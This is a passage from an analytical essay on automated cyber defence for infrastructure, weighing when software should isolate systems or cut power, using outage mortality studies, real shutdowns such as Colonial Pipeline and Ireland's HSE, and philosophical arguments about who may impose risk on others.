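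The two countries' central estimates total 173 extra deaths among about 55 million people, or roughly 3 per million. For a substation that serves 20,000 people, this would mean 0.06 deaths per ten-hour outage, or one death in every 16 outages. This scaling is crude, and the figure may be too high for an ordinary neighbourhood, because a national blackout also disrupts transport and emergency care over a wide area, whereas people in a local one can go to a relative across town. The figure may be too low for a neighbourhood with a hospital and several nursing homes.

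McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026), in *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, studied smaller outages, using the records of more than 23 million older Americans. They compared days within the same county that fell on the same weekday of the same month. When at least 1% of a county's customers had lost power for eight hours or more, emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease were 2.0% higher the next day, and respiratory admissions were 2.5% higher the same day. When at least 5% of customers were affected, the increases were 3.1% and 6.7%. The increases were probably larger among people who lost power, since up to 99% of the residents in an "exposed" county may have had electricity throughout. The data also did not separate planned outages from unplanned ones, whereas the distributor's customers would get no warning.

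McBrien and colleagues found no safe minimum duration. Admissions rose by about 0.1% for each additional hour without power. If C = 40 in the example represents an eight-hour outage and harm grows in proportion to time, a distributor that could reliably restore power within one hour would lower C to 5 and the threshold to 5%. Opening the breaker would then pass the test with every resident counted. Speed of restoration may therefore matter as much as the quality of the detector. However, harm is unlikely to grow in proportion to time for everyone. Many batteries for home medical equipment last about eight hours, so their users may be safe for most of a working day and then in immediate danger, while someone in a lift is in trouble as soon as the power goes out.

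C also depends heavily on who is connected and when.

- **Nursing homes.** In Florida after Hurricane Irma, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found mortality roughly 25% higher at seven days among residents of nursing homes that lost power, and about 10% higher at 30 days.
- **A large city.** *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, cites about 90 excess deaths in New York during the blackout of August 2003, an increase of 28%. Stopped lifts and slower ambulances may have contributed.
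- **A different season or cause.** *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality in the Tokyo area, and lists the timing and the cause of an outage among the factors that determine its effect on health.
- **One district.** A severed cable cut power to 30,000 households in Berlin for several days in 2019. *Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages* describes how nursing-home residents had to move and how the outage affected a hospital unit with 23 intensive or intermediate care patients.

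The Berlin case is closest in scale to a substation. It suggests that an average per million people is a poor guide locally, and that the distributor would do better to find out who on its lines depends on a ventilator. It also means that a single C, set at installation, will be wrong for part of the year. *REACT* (2024), which describes an intrusion response system for vehicles, distinguishes fixed costs for each response from costs that the software recalculates from live data. A distributor could at least raise C while the hospital's generator is out of service and on very hot days, when McBrien and colleagues found that outages had a larger effect on heart admissions.

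### Planning several moves ahead

The basic rule deals with one alarm and one action, but an intrusion usually takes several steps, and the defender may get several chances to respond. Booker and Musman (2020), two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, extend the same reasoning to a sequence of decisions. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* treats cyber defence as a partially observable Markov decision problem, a standard mathematical description of a situation in which the decision-maker can't see the true state of the system and each action changes that state with some probability.

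Users supply the values by scoring the outcomes they care about. They also give their initial beliefs about which machines an intruder may already control, and any procedures the software should prefer or must follow. They can add hints that narrow the search. A separate model links each computer to the work that depends on it, so that a compromised machine counts according to the harm it does to that work, which may be financial loss, loss of reputation or loss of life.

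The planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the network, rather than a single yes-or-no judgement about whether an attack is happening. It samples those states and simulates what could follow from each, including the attacker's moves and sensor errors. It then picks the action with the best expected total score, reads the sensors again, updates its probabilities and repeats. In the basic rule, p comes from the planner's running estimate, and C and L come from the users' scores.

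Booker and Musman first studied a network of four machines: two targets and two machines between them and the attacker. The defender earned 10 points for every step without a compromised target and lost 800 if the attacker reached one. It lost 30 points for resetting one of the middle machines and 50 for resetting everything. By the basic rule, a single reset that was sure to stop an attack would be worth making if the probability of that attack was at least about 4%. Booker and Musman say they chose these scores "somewhat arbitrarily", much as researchers did for the simulators used to train defence software.

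Even for this tiny network, the plans were complicated. When the sensors sometimes gave false alarms and the attacker often paused, the best plan included a long chain of steps in case repeated false alarms were hiding a real compromise. Some plans had more than 100,000 decision points, too many for any risk owner to read and approve, so a review would have to rely on the scores used to produce the plan and on tests of the plan itself.

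Their other test simulated an office task in which a program combines sales and inventory files. The attacker stole a user's credentials, moved to the file server and altered files. The sensors missed the theft but detected the move. The planner restored the server, which removed the attacker but left the stolen credentials usable. When Booker and Musman added the option of disabling the user's account, the planner preferred it because it stopped the attack completely, assuming that disabling an account was "not too costly". That is probably true of a clerk's account, but the planner could do serious harm by disabling the account that a control room uses to operate a substation, unless someone had set it to treat that action as much more harmful.

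Both tests were small simulations, so they suggest that the method can produce sensible plans, but not that it would do so on a company's real network. The later *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) goes further, with experiments on a testbed. It describes strategies for deciding when to respond automatically and when to alert an operator. As with the earlier method, someone has to decide how much weight to give disruption.

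### When nobody knows how common attacks are

The least certain number in the substation example is the first, the probability of an attack. A distributor may never have had a confirmed attack on a substation, and even Axelsson described his attack probabilities as subjective. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that judging a detector by its costs may require an estimate of how often unknown attacks happen, which nobody can get by counting known attacks.

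The estimate matters a great deal. This table changes only the share of events that are attacks and keeps the same detector and harms, with all residents counted.

| Attacks among events | p after an alarm | Isolate the gateway (needs 2%)? | Open the breaker (needs 40%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | Yes | Yes |

A tenfold error in either direction changes one of the two decisions, and errors that large are easy to make here. Even confusion over what counts as an "event" can cause one, because a rate per login is very different from a rate per network packet.

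It is easier to start with the attack rate at which each action breaks even. Isolating the gateway is worthwhile if more than about 1 event in 4,850 is an attack, and opening the breaker is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 150 is. The risk owner then only has to judge whether the true rate lies between those two figures. Security staff who disagree about whether 1 event in 500 or 1 in 3,000 is an attack can still recommend the same settings. If the plausible range includes a break-even point, the risk owner can't decide by arithmetic alone and should know that before signing.

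### Harms that resist a common scale

The rule needs L and C in the same units, but a damaged transformer, six hours without a view of the substation and a patient's death have no natural unit in common. Many systems avoid the problem by using broad categories. *Survivor* (2019), a system that responds to intrusions in ordinary operating systems, rates harm in words such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable. Its designers accept that this invites bias, but the categories need less data and are easier for people to understand.

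Ratings such as "low" and "high" don't imply more knowledge than anyone has, but nobody can divide one by the other to get a threshold. Assigning numbers to the categories doesn't solve this. REACT represents an action's effect on availability as 0, 1, 10 or 100. If a distributor used that scale for C, moving an action from 1 to 10, or from 10 to 100, would make its threshold ten times higher, and two sensible people could easily disagree about which category is right.

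The threshold also depends on value judgements that measurement cannot settle. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how bad the decision-maker considers harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. Someone who considers treatment harm twice as bad has twice the threshold of someone who weighs the two equally. A distributor might similarly consider a blackout it causes worse than an equal one caused by an intruder. Doubling C for that reason would raise the breaker's threshold to 80%. A patient can choose the weight and lives with the result, but residents near a substation usually have no say in the distributor's choice.

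A workable compromise is to keep the harms separate for as long as possible. The risk owner can judge whether the action is acceptable at a given p from a statement such as "about one extra death in 16 outages, against an even chance of losing a transformer". That judgement implies a ratio of C to L, which others can compare with the ratios implied by the owner's other decisions. The comparison exposes inconsistent values, though it won't make anyone's values correct.

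### Attackers who want the isolation

An intruder who knows how an automated defence behaves may prefer to trigger it rather than get past it. A few suspicious commands could make the electricity distributor's own software disconnect a gateway or open a breaker. The alarm would be correct, since someone is attacking, but acting on it would prevent no harm and would do the damage the intruder wanted.

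Suppose half of the real attacks on the substation are of this kind. The average harm averted falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold for isolating the gateway rises from 2% to 4%, which still justifies isolation. The breaker threshold that the company calculated from its own losses rises from 5% to 10%, so the breaker should now stay closed. The tool may not detect this change, because provocations count as real attacks and therefore raise p even as they reduce the benefit of acting. Being more confident that an alarm is genuine does not prevent this error.

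An intruder can also exploit the defence over a longer period. Axelsson thought that a security officer who faced frequent false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, and mentioned that the best time for burglars to defeat an alarm system is during the day, when staff are used to it going off by mistake. Someone who triggered an isolation every night for two weeks might well persuade the distributor to exempt the gateway from automatic isolation, and could then attack it undisturbed.

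This argument is based on incentives rather than recorded cases, and the planning research does not test it. In Booker and Musman's four-machine game, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so provoking a reset would have earned the attacker 30 points. However, they modelled a greedy attacker with a fixed strategy of causing damage as soon as possible, which would not try to provoke a reset. They say their method could also plan against a worst-case opponent, which would be the more useful test for a substation.

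*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a 2017 NATO research workshop in Prague, describes a related problem with military robots that guard a site. When an adversary probes the area, the robots can stay silent to keep their positions secret, respond with minimal force, or respond with full force. The report treats the choice among these as a question for basic research.

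### Many sites reacting at once

The same NATO report gives an example of defences that are reasonable individually but harmful together. Each of several network gateways learns to reduce its performance when traffic from a single source suddenly increases. In an emergency, traffic rises everywhere, so all the gateways slow down when people most need them. Kott and colleagues describe slower traffic, not isolation, but cutting links altogether would presumably make the effect worse.

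The substation calculation set C = 2 on the assumption that the control room could send a crew. Suppose the distributor has 50 substations with the same tool, but only enough crews for five. If all 50 tools raise an alarm at once and isolate their gateways, the first five isolations do 2 points of harm each. The other 45 might do 10 points each because no crew is available. Their threshold would then be 10%, slightly above p, so those 45 isolations would be expected to do more harm than they avert, even though every tool worked as configured.

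Simultaneous alarms also make p harder to judge. It could be much higher than 9% if the cause is a coordinated attack, or close to zero if a faulty update has made every copy of the tool flag the same harmless traffic. A tool with data from only its own substation can't distinguish between these causes or account for how many crews are left. Kott and colleagues suggest giving devices different decision logic, as people have, so that they don't all fail in the same way. That would make it less likely that all 50 gateways went offline together, but the distributor would have to justify several sets of thresholds instead of one.

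## What earlier shutdowns cost and who ordered them

The substation's figures were invented, but organisations have cut off their own systems during real attacks, and several have had to explain the decision in public. Four cases from 2021 to 2025 involved a fuel pipeline, a national health service, a processor of medical payments and a carmaker. People ordered the first three shutdowns, and press coverage says the carmaker also switched off its own network. These cases are evidence of the harm isolation can do, but not of how well software would have made the same decisions.

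### The four shutdowns

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it shut down its whole pipeline after an employee found a ransom note on the business network. The note came from ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money for the key.

A week later, ransomware struck the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. The HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, is the most thorough public account of any of the four cases.

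Change Healthcare handles claims and payments between American medical practices and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, cut the connections to Change's data centres when ransomware struck on 21 February 2024. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that UnitedHealth disconnected Change from all its other systems.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for more than a month in 2025 as it shut down parts of its network, according to TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them*. This is an opinion article by an employee of a security supplier, so it is much weaker evidence than the testimony and official review available for the other shutdowns.

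| Case | What was cut off | Who ordered it | What they knew | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline | Control-room supervisor, under stop-work authority | Ransomware on the business network, state of the OT network unknown | Friday to the following Wednesday |
| Irish health service, 2021 | All HSE IT and the national network's internet connection | The HSE, through its Critical Incident Process | Hospitals had reported encrypted systems, full extent unknown | 130 days until about 99% of applications were back |
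| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Connections to Change's data centres | UnitedHealth, as owner | Systems encrypted, entry point unknown | Some services still missing after two months |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Parts of the company network | The company | Unclear | More than a month without production |

### Who gave the order

The order to shut down Colonial's pipeline came from the control room. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, gave the timeline in written testimony to Congress. An employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. and told the operations supervisor, who issued a stop-work order. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that the entire pipeline, which has about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C., had stopped. They shut it down to keep the ransomware from spreading to the OT network that controls the pipeline, if it had not already.

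The supervisor already had stop-work authority before the attack, which lets staff halt operations when they see a danger. At a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing a month after the shutdown, Blount described one response process for every threat, including an extension cord that somebody might trip over (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). This is close to pre-authorisation, though a person still judged whether the conditions applied. However, a rule broad enough to cover both an extension cord and the fuel supply of 50 million people gives a supervisor little help in weighing the harm to those people.

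Blount, the chief executive, made the ransom decision himself after Colonial had brought in lawyers and negotiators, and the company paid $4.4 million the next day. By contrast, a supervisor had less than an hour to decide on the shutdown, which stopped nearly half the East Coast's fuel. It makes sense to let a supervisor decide, because one who must first wake the chief executive may stop the pipeline too late. But this works only if someone senior has already settled how much public disruption the supervisor may cause, and nothing in Blount's testimony suggests that anyone had. He also told the senators that shutting down was "my decision and the employees' decision", which leaves some doubt about who the risk owner was.

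The person who ordered the shutdown in Ireland is even harder to identify. The attacker launched the ransomware at 1:00 a.m. on 14 May, and hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50. According to PwC's executive summary, the HSE then invoked its Critical Incident Process, which led to the decision to switch everything off. The summary doesn't name who made that decision, but it says that no single person at senior executive or management level was responsible for cybersecurity at the HSE. The interim chief information officer had a limited practical mandate over the organisations on the network.

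Some of those organisations did not belong to the HSE. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a chapter by Ireland's state auditor, notes that voluntary hospitals in the public system are separate legal and corporate entities. They also used the national network, and the HSE's decision cut them off from its shared services. PwC found that the connected organisations controlled their own IT to varying degrees but depended on one another for security, and that no "code of connection" set minimum standards for them all. Such a code could also have specified who had the authority to disconnect other organisations.

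The line of authority looks simpler at Change, because UnitedHealth cut off its own subsidiary. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the decision was extremely disruptive but right. The medical practices that relied on Change for their income had no part in the decision.

### Why the cuts were so broad

In all three of the better-documented cases, people cut off a lot because they did not know how far the intruder had got. Witty (2024) testified that UnitedHealth severed the connections at once because it did not know the entry point and wanted to prevent any further infection. According to an opening statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), the criminals had got in nine days earlier with stolen credentials. If UnitedHealth had known this, it might have been able to disconnect less.

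Colonial did not know whether the attack was confined to computers. Blount told the Senate committee that staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the pipeline to look for physical damage. He also said that a one percent chance that the OT system was compromised was enough to make shutting the pipeline down worthwhile. By the threshold rule, acting on a 1% probability makes sense only if the shutdown would avert more than 100 times the harm it causes. That is possible, because an intruder who could change the pressure in a fuel pipeline might be able to kill people, but Blount did not estimate either harm. When Senator Hassan asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyber attack on consumers or the economy, he replied that he "would not say that we approached it that way".

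The HSE had few ways to disconnect only part of the Irish network, which PwC describes as mainly "flat", meaning that it had few internal divisions. This made it easy for staff to reach the applications they needed, and for the attacker to move between organisations. On a well-divided network, the HSE might have isolated the infected hospitals and left the others connected. Dividing a network in advance reduces the harm that a later isolation causes, which may improve the trade-off between isolating systems and leaving them connected more than a better detector would.

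The HSE had also missed chances to make a much smaller shutdown. On 31 March, its antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use, on the first infected workstation. The software was in monitor mode, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, and nobody at the HSE identified an incident. The intruder first compromised the HSE's servers on 7 May, 37 days after that detection. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May, another sent alerts to the HSE's information office on 12 May, and the antivirus supplier emailed the security team about unhandled threats on 13 May.

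Using monitor mode is one way an organisation can accept a risk before anyone has discussed it. If the software had isolated that workstation in March, one person would have lost the use of a computer. The attack might have ended there, although the intruder could have sent another phishing email to someone else. This is the best argument for automated isolation in any of the four cases, but because it concerns an office computer, it does not support letting software switch off a hospital network.

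### Who bore the cost

The harm from Colonial's shutdown fell mainly on people who had never dealt with the company. The pipeline normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so a stoppage of more than five days held up roughly 500 million gallons, minus what staff moved by running small sections by hand. Senator Hawley said nearly 16,000 petrol stations had no fuel. Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues. Some of this was panic buying, which a company can hardly control but should expect. Colonial also paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, of which the Department of Justice recovered 63.7.

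Colonial limited the losses from its shutdown by keeping the pipeline under pressure, with people in the field reading the gauges, so that it could restart sooner. It also considered operating the whole system by hand, but concluded that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker. Blount said that many of the people who once ran the pipeline manually had retired or soon would. An owner who relies on manual operation to limit the losses from isolating systems depends on particular employees, and may need to revise its estimate of those losses when they leave.

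In Ireland, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Doctors lost patient records and laboratory systems, and the HSE lost its email and networked phones. Hospitals that still kept paper records arguably coped best. PwC found that the response teams could not focus on the most urgent work at first because nobody had listed which clinical systems to restore first. Staff also bore part of the risk. According to PwC's timeline, the clinical indemnity covering doctors, nurses and midwives against claims from patients is dated 21 May, a week after the shutdown.

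The HSE's chief executive said there was no indication that any patient had died because of the attack, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. That is only partly reassuring because, as with the Spanish blackout, a count of known deaths may miss most of the harm. A delayed scan or cancelled radiotherapy session might do harm months later that nobody would connect with the shutdown.

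For Change's customers, the problem was getting paid. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* describes efforts to help medical practices, particularly smaller and rural ones, through a complicated new reimbursement process so that they could stay open. A large hospital group can usually borrow to cover two months of delayed payments, but a rural practice with two doctors may not be able to, so each pound or dollar delayed does more harm to those with the smallest reserves. An estimate based on total payments delayed would not show this difference.

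TechRadar reported a loss of £485 million at Jaguar Land Rover, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. The £883 million difference doesn't isolate the cost of the shutdown. It would also include the damage the attackers did directly and the effects of other changes over the year, such as in demand, prices and tariffs. The shutdown accounts for an unknown part of the rest. The figure also excludes losses at suppliers, who had nobody to sell parts to while production was stopped.

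### What would have happened otherwise

To judge a shutdown, one would need to know what the attack would have done without it. The incident's total cost is a poor substitute because it mixes harm from the attack with harm from the response.

The Stack reports that the ransomware affected more than 80% of the IT at Ireland's health service, the HSE. If "affected" means encrypted, most of those machines would have been useless even if the HSE had left them on. The shutdown would then have added the temporary loss of the rest, and its main benefit would have been to protect those machines and the connected hospitals from encryption. If the 80% includes healthy machines that the HSE switched off, the shutdown caused a larger loss.

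According to PwC, the attack could have been far worse if the criminals had targeted medical devices, destroyed data at scale or encrypted cloud systems such as the one for COVID-19 vaccination. Those outcomes depended on the attacker's skill and intentions. PwC credits the shutdown with removing the attacker's access, but its executive summary does not include the shutdown among the factors that reduced the harm. The factors it lists are the simplicity of the attack, the release of the decryption key, the efforts of staff, national support and lessons from earlier crises.

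The attacker's decision to post the decryption key makes the estimate even harder, because it heavily affected the total cost but had nothing to do with the choice to disconnect. The attacker posted the key on 20 May without receiving a ransom. Even with it, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications by 14 June. PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key, and that some data would have been lost, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

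The Colonial shutdown may not have prevented any harm. A month later, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had reached the OT network, and Blount said that DarkSide, the group responsible, did not typically enter such networks. The supervisor did not have this information at 5:00 a.m., so it does not make the decision wrong. Colonial had to restore critical IT systems before it could restart safely, so the pipeline might have had to stop later that day even without the stop-work order. The order may therefore have caused all five days of lost fuel deliveries or only a few hours of them.

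A reviewer can narrow such a range afterwards. The shutdown probably prevented harm if investigators find that the intruder held working passwords for the systems it isolated or had already tried to reach them, and probably didn't if the intruder had no route to them. This evidence doesn't show what the intruder intended, but it is more useful than the chief executive's opinion that the decision was right.

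The question has received limited attention in public inquiries. The senators spent much of their time with Blount on the ransom, on an old remote-access account that lacked a second login check, and on whether Colonial had telephoned CISA. Senator Portman called the disconnection appropriate in his opening statement, before the senators had heard any evidence. Hassan's question about public costs was one of the few relevant to whether the company should have been ready to cut off so many people.

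### Why comparing two victims proves little

Another approach is to compare the results of organisations that acted differently. The Irish case seems ideal for this. On 13 May, the day before the ransomware took effect, one hospital and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their networks. The HSE did not act on the warnings it received and lost its systems for months.

Prompt containment may explain only part of the difference. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations, only around 15 people in cybersecurity roles, and an intruder who had been inside for eight weeks. The hospital and the department may have had better staff, a smaller network to watch or an attacker who had spent less time inside. Any of these would have made an attack easier to stop and could also explain why the hospital and the department acted sooner. PwC's summary does not say whether software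 or people stopped the attacks, so the comparison can't support automation in particular.

Comparisons with an average can also mislead. The Comptroller and Auditor General compares the HSE's 57 days to detect the attack with an average of 207, and its 130 days to restore service with an average of 70. The 57 days ended when the ransomware revealed the attack, so the figure does not show that the HSE was good at detection. If the intruder had waited longer, the figure would have been worse with the same defences.

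Colonial and the HSE are an equally poor comparison, because they counted different things as recovery. Colonial paid the ransom and was pumping fuel again within a week, while the HSE refused to pay and needed four months. The refusal can't explain most of that gap, because the HSE had a working decryption key a week after the attack. Colonial needed only certain critical systems to restart its pipeline and was still restoring seven finance systems in June, whereas the HSE had 1,087 applications to recover.

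The same caution applies to the British retailers Co-op and Marks and Spencer, both attacked in spring 2025. Two companies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one difference. A better study would follow dozens of similar sites, some with automatic isolation and some without, and count every attack and false alarm at each. Even then, the owners who chose automation might already have taken security more seriously, unless the study assigned it at random.

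### When security software causes the outage

None of the four cases involved a false alarm, but in April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify a core Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. Many computers running Windows XP crashed or kept restarting. The software was acting within the permission its owners had given it to deal with viruses. The case is old and involved a file rather than a network connection, but a tool that isolates systems could make the same kind of error.

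The much larger CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began with a faulty update to the company's security software, which crashed Windows computers around the world, including those of airlines and hospitals. The software had not detected an attack or isolated anything, so a higher detection threshold would not have prevented the crashes. The outage is relevant to the setting for automatic updates. It also illustrates the risk of using the same tool at 50 substations, because otherwise unrelated customers lost the use of their computers on the same day.

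*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing automated cyber defence, draws the same distinction. It cites CrowdStrike only as an example of how widely security software can disrupt services, and illustrates a false alarm with an invented scenario. In the scenario, a defence agent detects many files being renamed on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, so it isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account. But the files were part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service.

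The tool in this scenario passes most of Kang and colleagues' audit. The logs are complete, a qualified person could have intervened in time, and the rollback works. It fails because nobody had entered the migration in its operating limits, so it acted without the approval it should have needed during that period. The results are illustrative and do not come from measuring a real security team. Still, the fault is an ordinary one, because security staff run the tool while operations staff schedule the work and keep the calendar that would have prevented the outage.

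Few false isolations are well documented, which is weak evidence that they are rare. Even at the precision Microsoft claims, its many customers would together see a large number of mistaken isolations. Most of these probably end with a call to the help desk. A more serious one may look like an ordinary IT failure to outsiders, and the affected company has little reason to correct them.

### Who reports the successes

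Successful automated containment is also poorly documented. If software isolates one laptop and the attack ends, there is no outage to investigate and no reason to summon a chief executive to explain it. The owner may prefer not to mention that an intruder got in. The supplier has the data and a motive to publish, so the public mostly sees the results the supplier considers its best. Microsoft's account of the QNET response is an example, though it may be entirely accurate.

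Suppliers also help to publicise the failures. The TechRadar article, written by an employee of Thrive, which sells security services, uses Jaguar Land Rover's loss to introduce the threat of autonomous attacks. A buyer who reads such articles will see large losses without automation and quick recoveries with it, but won't see the attacks that did no damage or the isolations that were unnecessary.

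The Irish antivirus alert has the same problem. It is one of the few public cases in which software raised a correct alarm, nobody acted and an outside reviewer recorded what followed. But PwC investigated it only because it ended in disaster. Other organisations will have ignored similar alerts without suffering an attack, and nobody commissioned a report on those. A buyer would need the outcomes of all such alerts to estimate the value of acting on one. Suppliers could publish these outcomes for their own products, along with the number of isolations that customers reversed and how long each one lasted. A buyer can ask for these figures before signing, and can collect them from its own network by running the tool in monitor mode for a few months, if somebody reads the alerts.

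## Who may accept a risk that falls on other people

Even complete figures on false isolations and missed attacks would not settle how many of each are acceptable, or who may decide when the people who lose power do not own the tool. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether experts can avoid such judgements, and their disagreement suggests a practical way to divide the work.

### Why a threshold contains a value judgement

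In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements in the core of their work, not only when they choose what to study. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. Anyone who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Most people would want great confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

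This argument applies closely to detection thresholds. A tool that isolates a machine at a score of 80 out of 100 acts without proof of an attack, so whoever chose 80 decided that this much evidence was enough. If the same threshold applies to a laptop, a control gateway and a circuit breaker, that person either thought a mistake would be equally bad for all three or never considered the question. Rudner similarly asked how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the problem in that form. According to a statistics textbook he cites, the customary significance levels, such as 5%, became standard through use, without any rigid theoretical justification. Many default thresholds in security software probably have a similar history.

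Rudner argued that an expert who only reports a probability, and lets somebody else decide what to do about it, must still judge whether the evidence is good enough. In his view, reporting that the probability is 9% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 9%.

Richard Jeffrey defends the reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict on its safety would not suit both. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give both people the same probability and let each decide according to what is at stake, or make a separate decision for each use.

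Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He still listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, along with the practical difficulty of using probabilities in this way.

Jeffrey seems right about how a defence tool should be designed. The detector should pass on an estimate of how likely an attack is, and someone accountable for the harm each action could cause should set the threshold for that action. If the detector outputs only "attack" and this triggers both the gateway isolation and the breaker, the two actions share one threshold even though their potential harms differ.

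Rudner's objection still applies. A score of 80 is not a probability until an engineer converts it into one, using assumptions about how common attacks are. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion, arguing that science advisers have deep-seated pragmatic reasons for making value judgements. Engineers can at least make their share of the judgement visible. For example, they could tell the electricity distributor that a threshold of 80 would wrongly isolate the gateway between five and fifteen times a year, while a threshold of 90 would do so once or twice, and say how many more attacks the higher threshold would miss. Someone else can then choose between 80 and 90 before the tool goes into service.

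An engineer and a hospital manager can disagree about a tool without either being wrong about the facts. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) gives the example of someone who checks a revolver and says they know it is empty, but still objects when another person points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger. The evidence is the same, but a mistake could now kill them. Similarly, a hospital may reasonably want more evidence before its electricity depends on a detector that an engineer reasonably calls reliable.

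### When exposing someone to a risk is permissible

Choosing the threshold by adding up the harms ignores who suffers them. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he has done the job. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas to 10, so adding up the harms would mean sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse, because it would be unfair to impose nearly certain death on one individual. Many people would disagree with him, given the ten expected deaths from releasing the gas. But even they would probably want to know whether the repairman had agreed to go, which can't be learned from adding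 up expected deaths.

Hansson also limits the usual defence of adding up harms, that it minimises total harm in the long run. This defence works for road safety because there are enough accidents for chance to even out, and it should work equally well for thousands of laptop isolations. But a distributor may open a breaker on a suspected attack only once in twenty years. Chance can't even out over one event, unless the distributor treats it as one of a much larger group of decisions that all follow the same rule.

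In place of adding up, Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, and asks when something else may override it. He works through five rules:

1. The total benefit must exceed the risk. This lets a company endanger one person to enrich another.
2. The benefit to the exposed person must exceed her risk. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that might hit her.
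3. People may also expose one another to the same risk if each of them gains overall. This permits driving, but not exchanges of different risks, such as living near each other's factories.
4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This permits such exchanges, but also a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains almost nothing.
5. That system must also be equitable.

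He proposes the fifth rule as a preliminary criterion that needs more detail. He supplied some of that detail in his 2013 book, *The Ethics of Risk*. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) turned it into four questions in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*. Is the risk part of a practice that persistently seeks justice? Does the practice work to the individual's advantage? Does she in fact accept it, by using its benefits? Does she have as much influence over her exposure as everyone similarly exposed could have without losing those benefits?

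### A patient on the substation's line

Suppose a woman served by the invented substation uses a ventilator at home with a four-hour battery. The distributor wants its tool to open the breaker when the tool detects a possible attack, mainly to protect the transformers. A damaged transformer could leave the area without power for days instead of hours. That difference matters a great deal to her neighbours but less to her, because she would have to leave for hospital within four hours either way. If some alarms are false, she will make that journey more often with the tool than without it.

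The distributor does badly on the first question if it has never found out that she exists, because a practice can hardly be designed to treat people justly if nobody has counted them.

The answer to the second question depends on what counts as the practice. The electricity system as a whole works greatly to her advantage, since she could not live at home without it, but automatic opening of this breaker probably does not. Rogers and colleagues met the same difficulty when they applied the questions to preventive medicine. A universal health service clearly benefits everybody, but a particular screening programme may not. The narrower reading is fairer here because the distributor could keep supplying electricity without letting the software control the breaker. Under the broader reading, a company could justify almost any risk by pointing out that its customers need electricity.

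She accepts the risk in the sense that she uses electricity, but only one company runs wires to her house, and she may never have heard of the tool. Rogers and colleagues warn that what people tolerate in an existing system is a poor guide to what they would accept if they had alternatives.

Finally, she has no influence over the setting, but neither does anybody else on the line, so her influence is equal to theirs. Rogers and colleagues note that a practice in which nobody has a say would formally satisfy the fourth question but defeat its purpose. They doubt that any practice could satisfy it fully, since even drivers have few formal chances to influence traffic rules.

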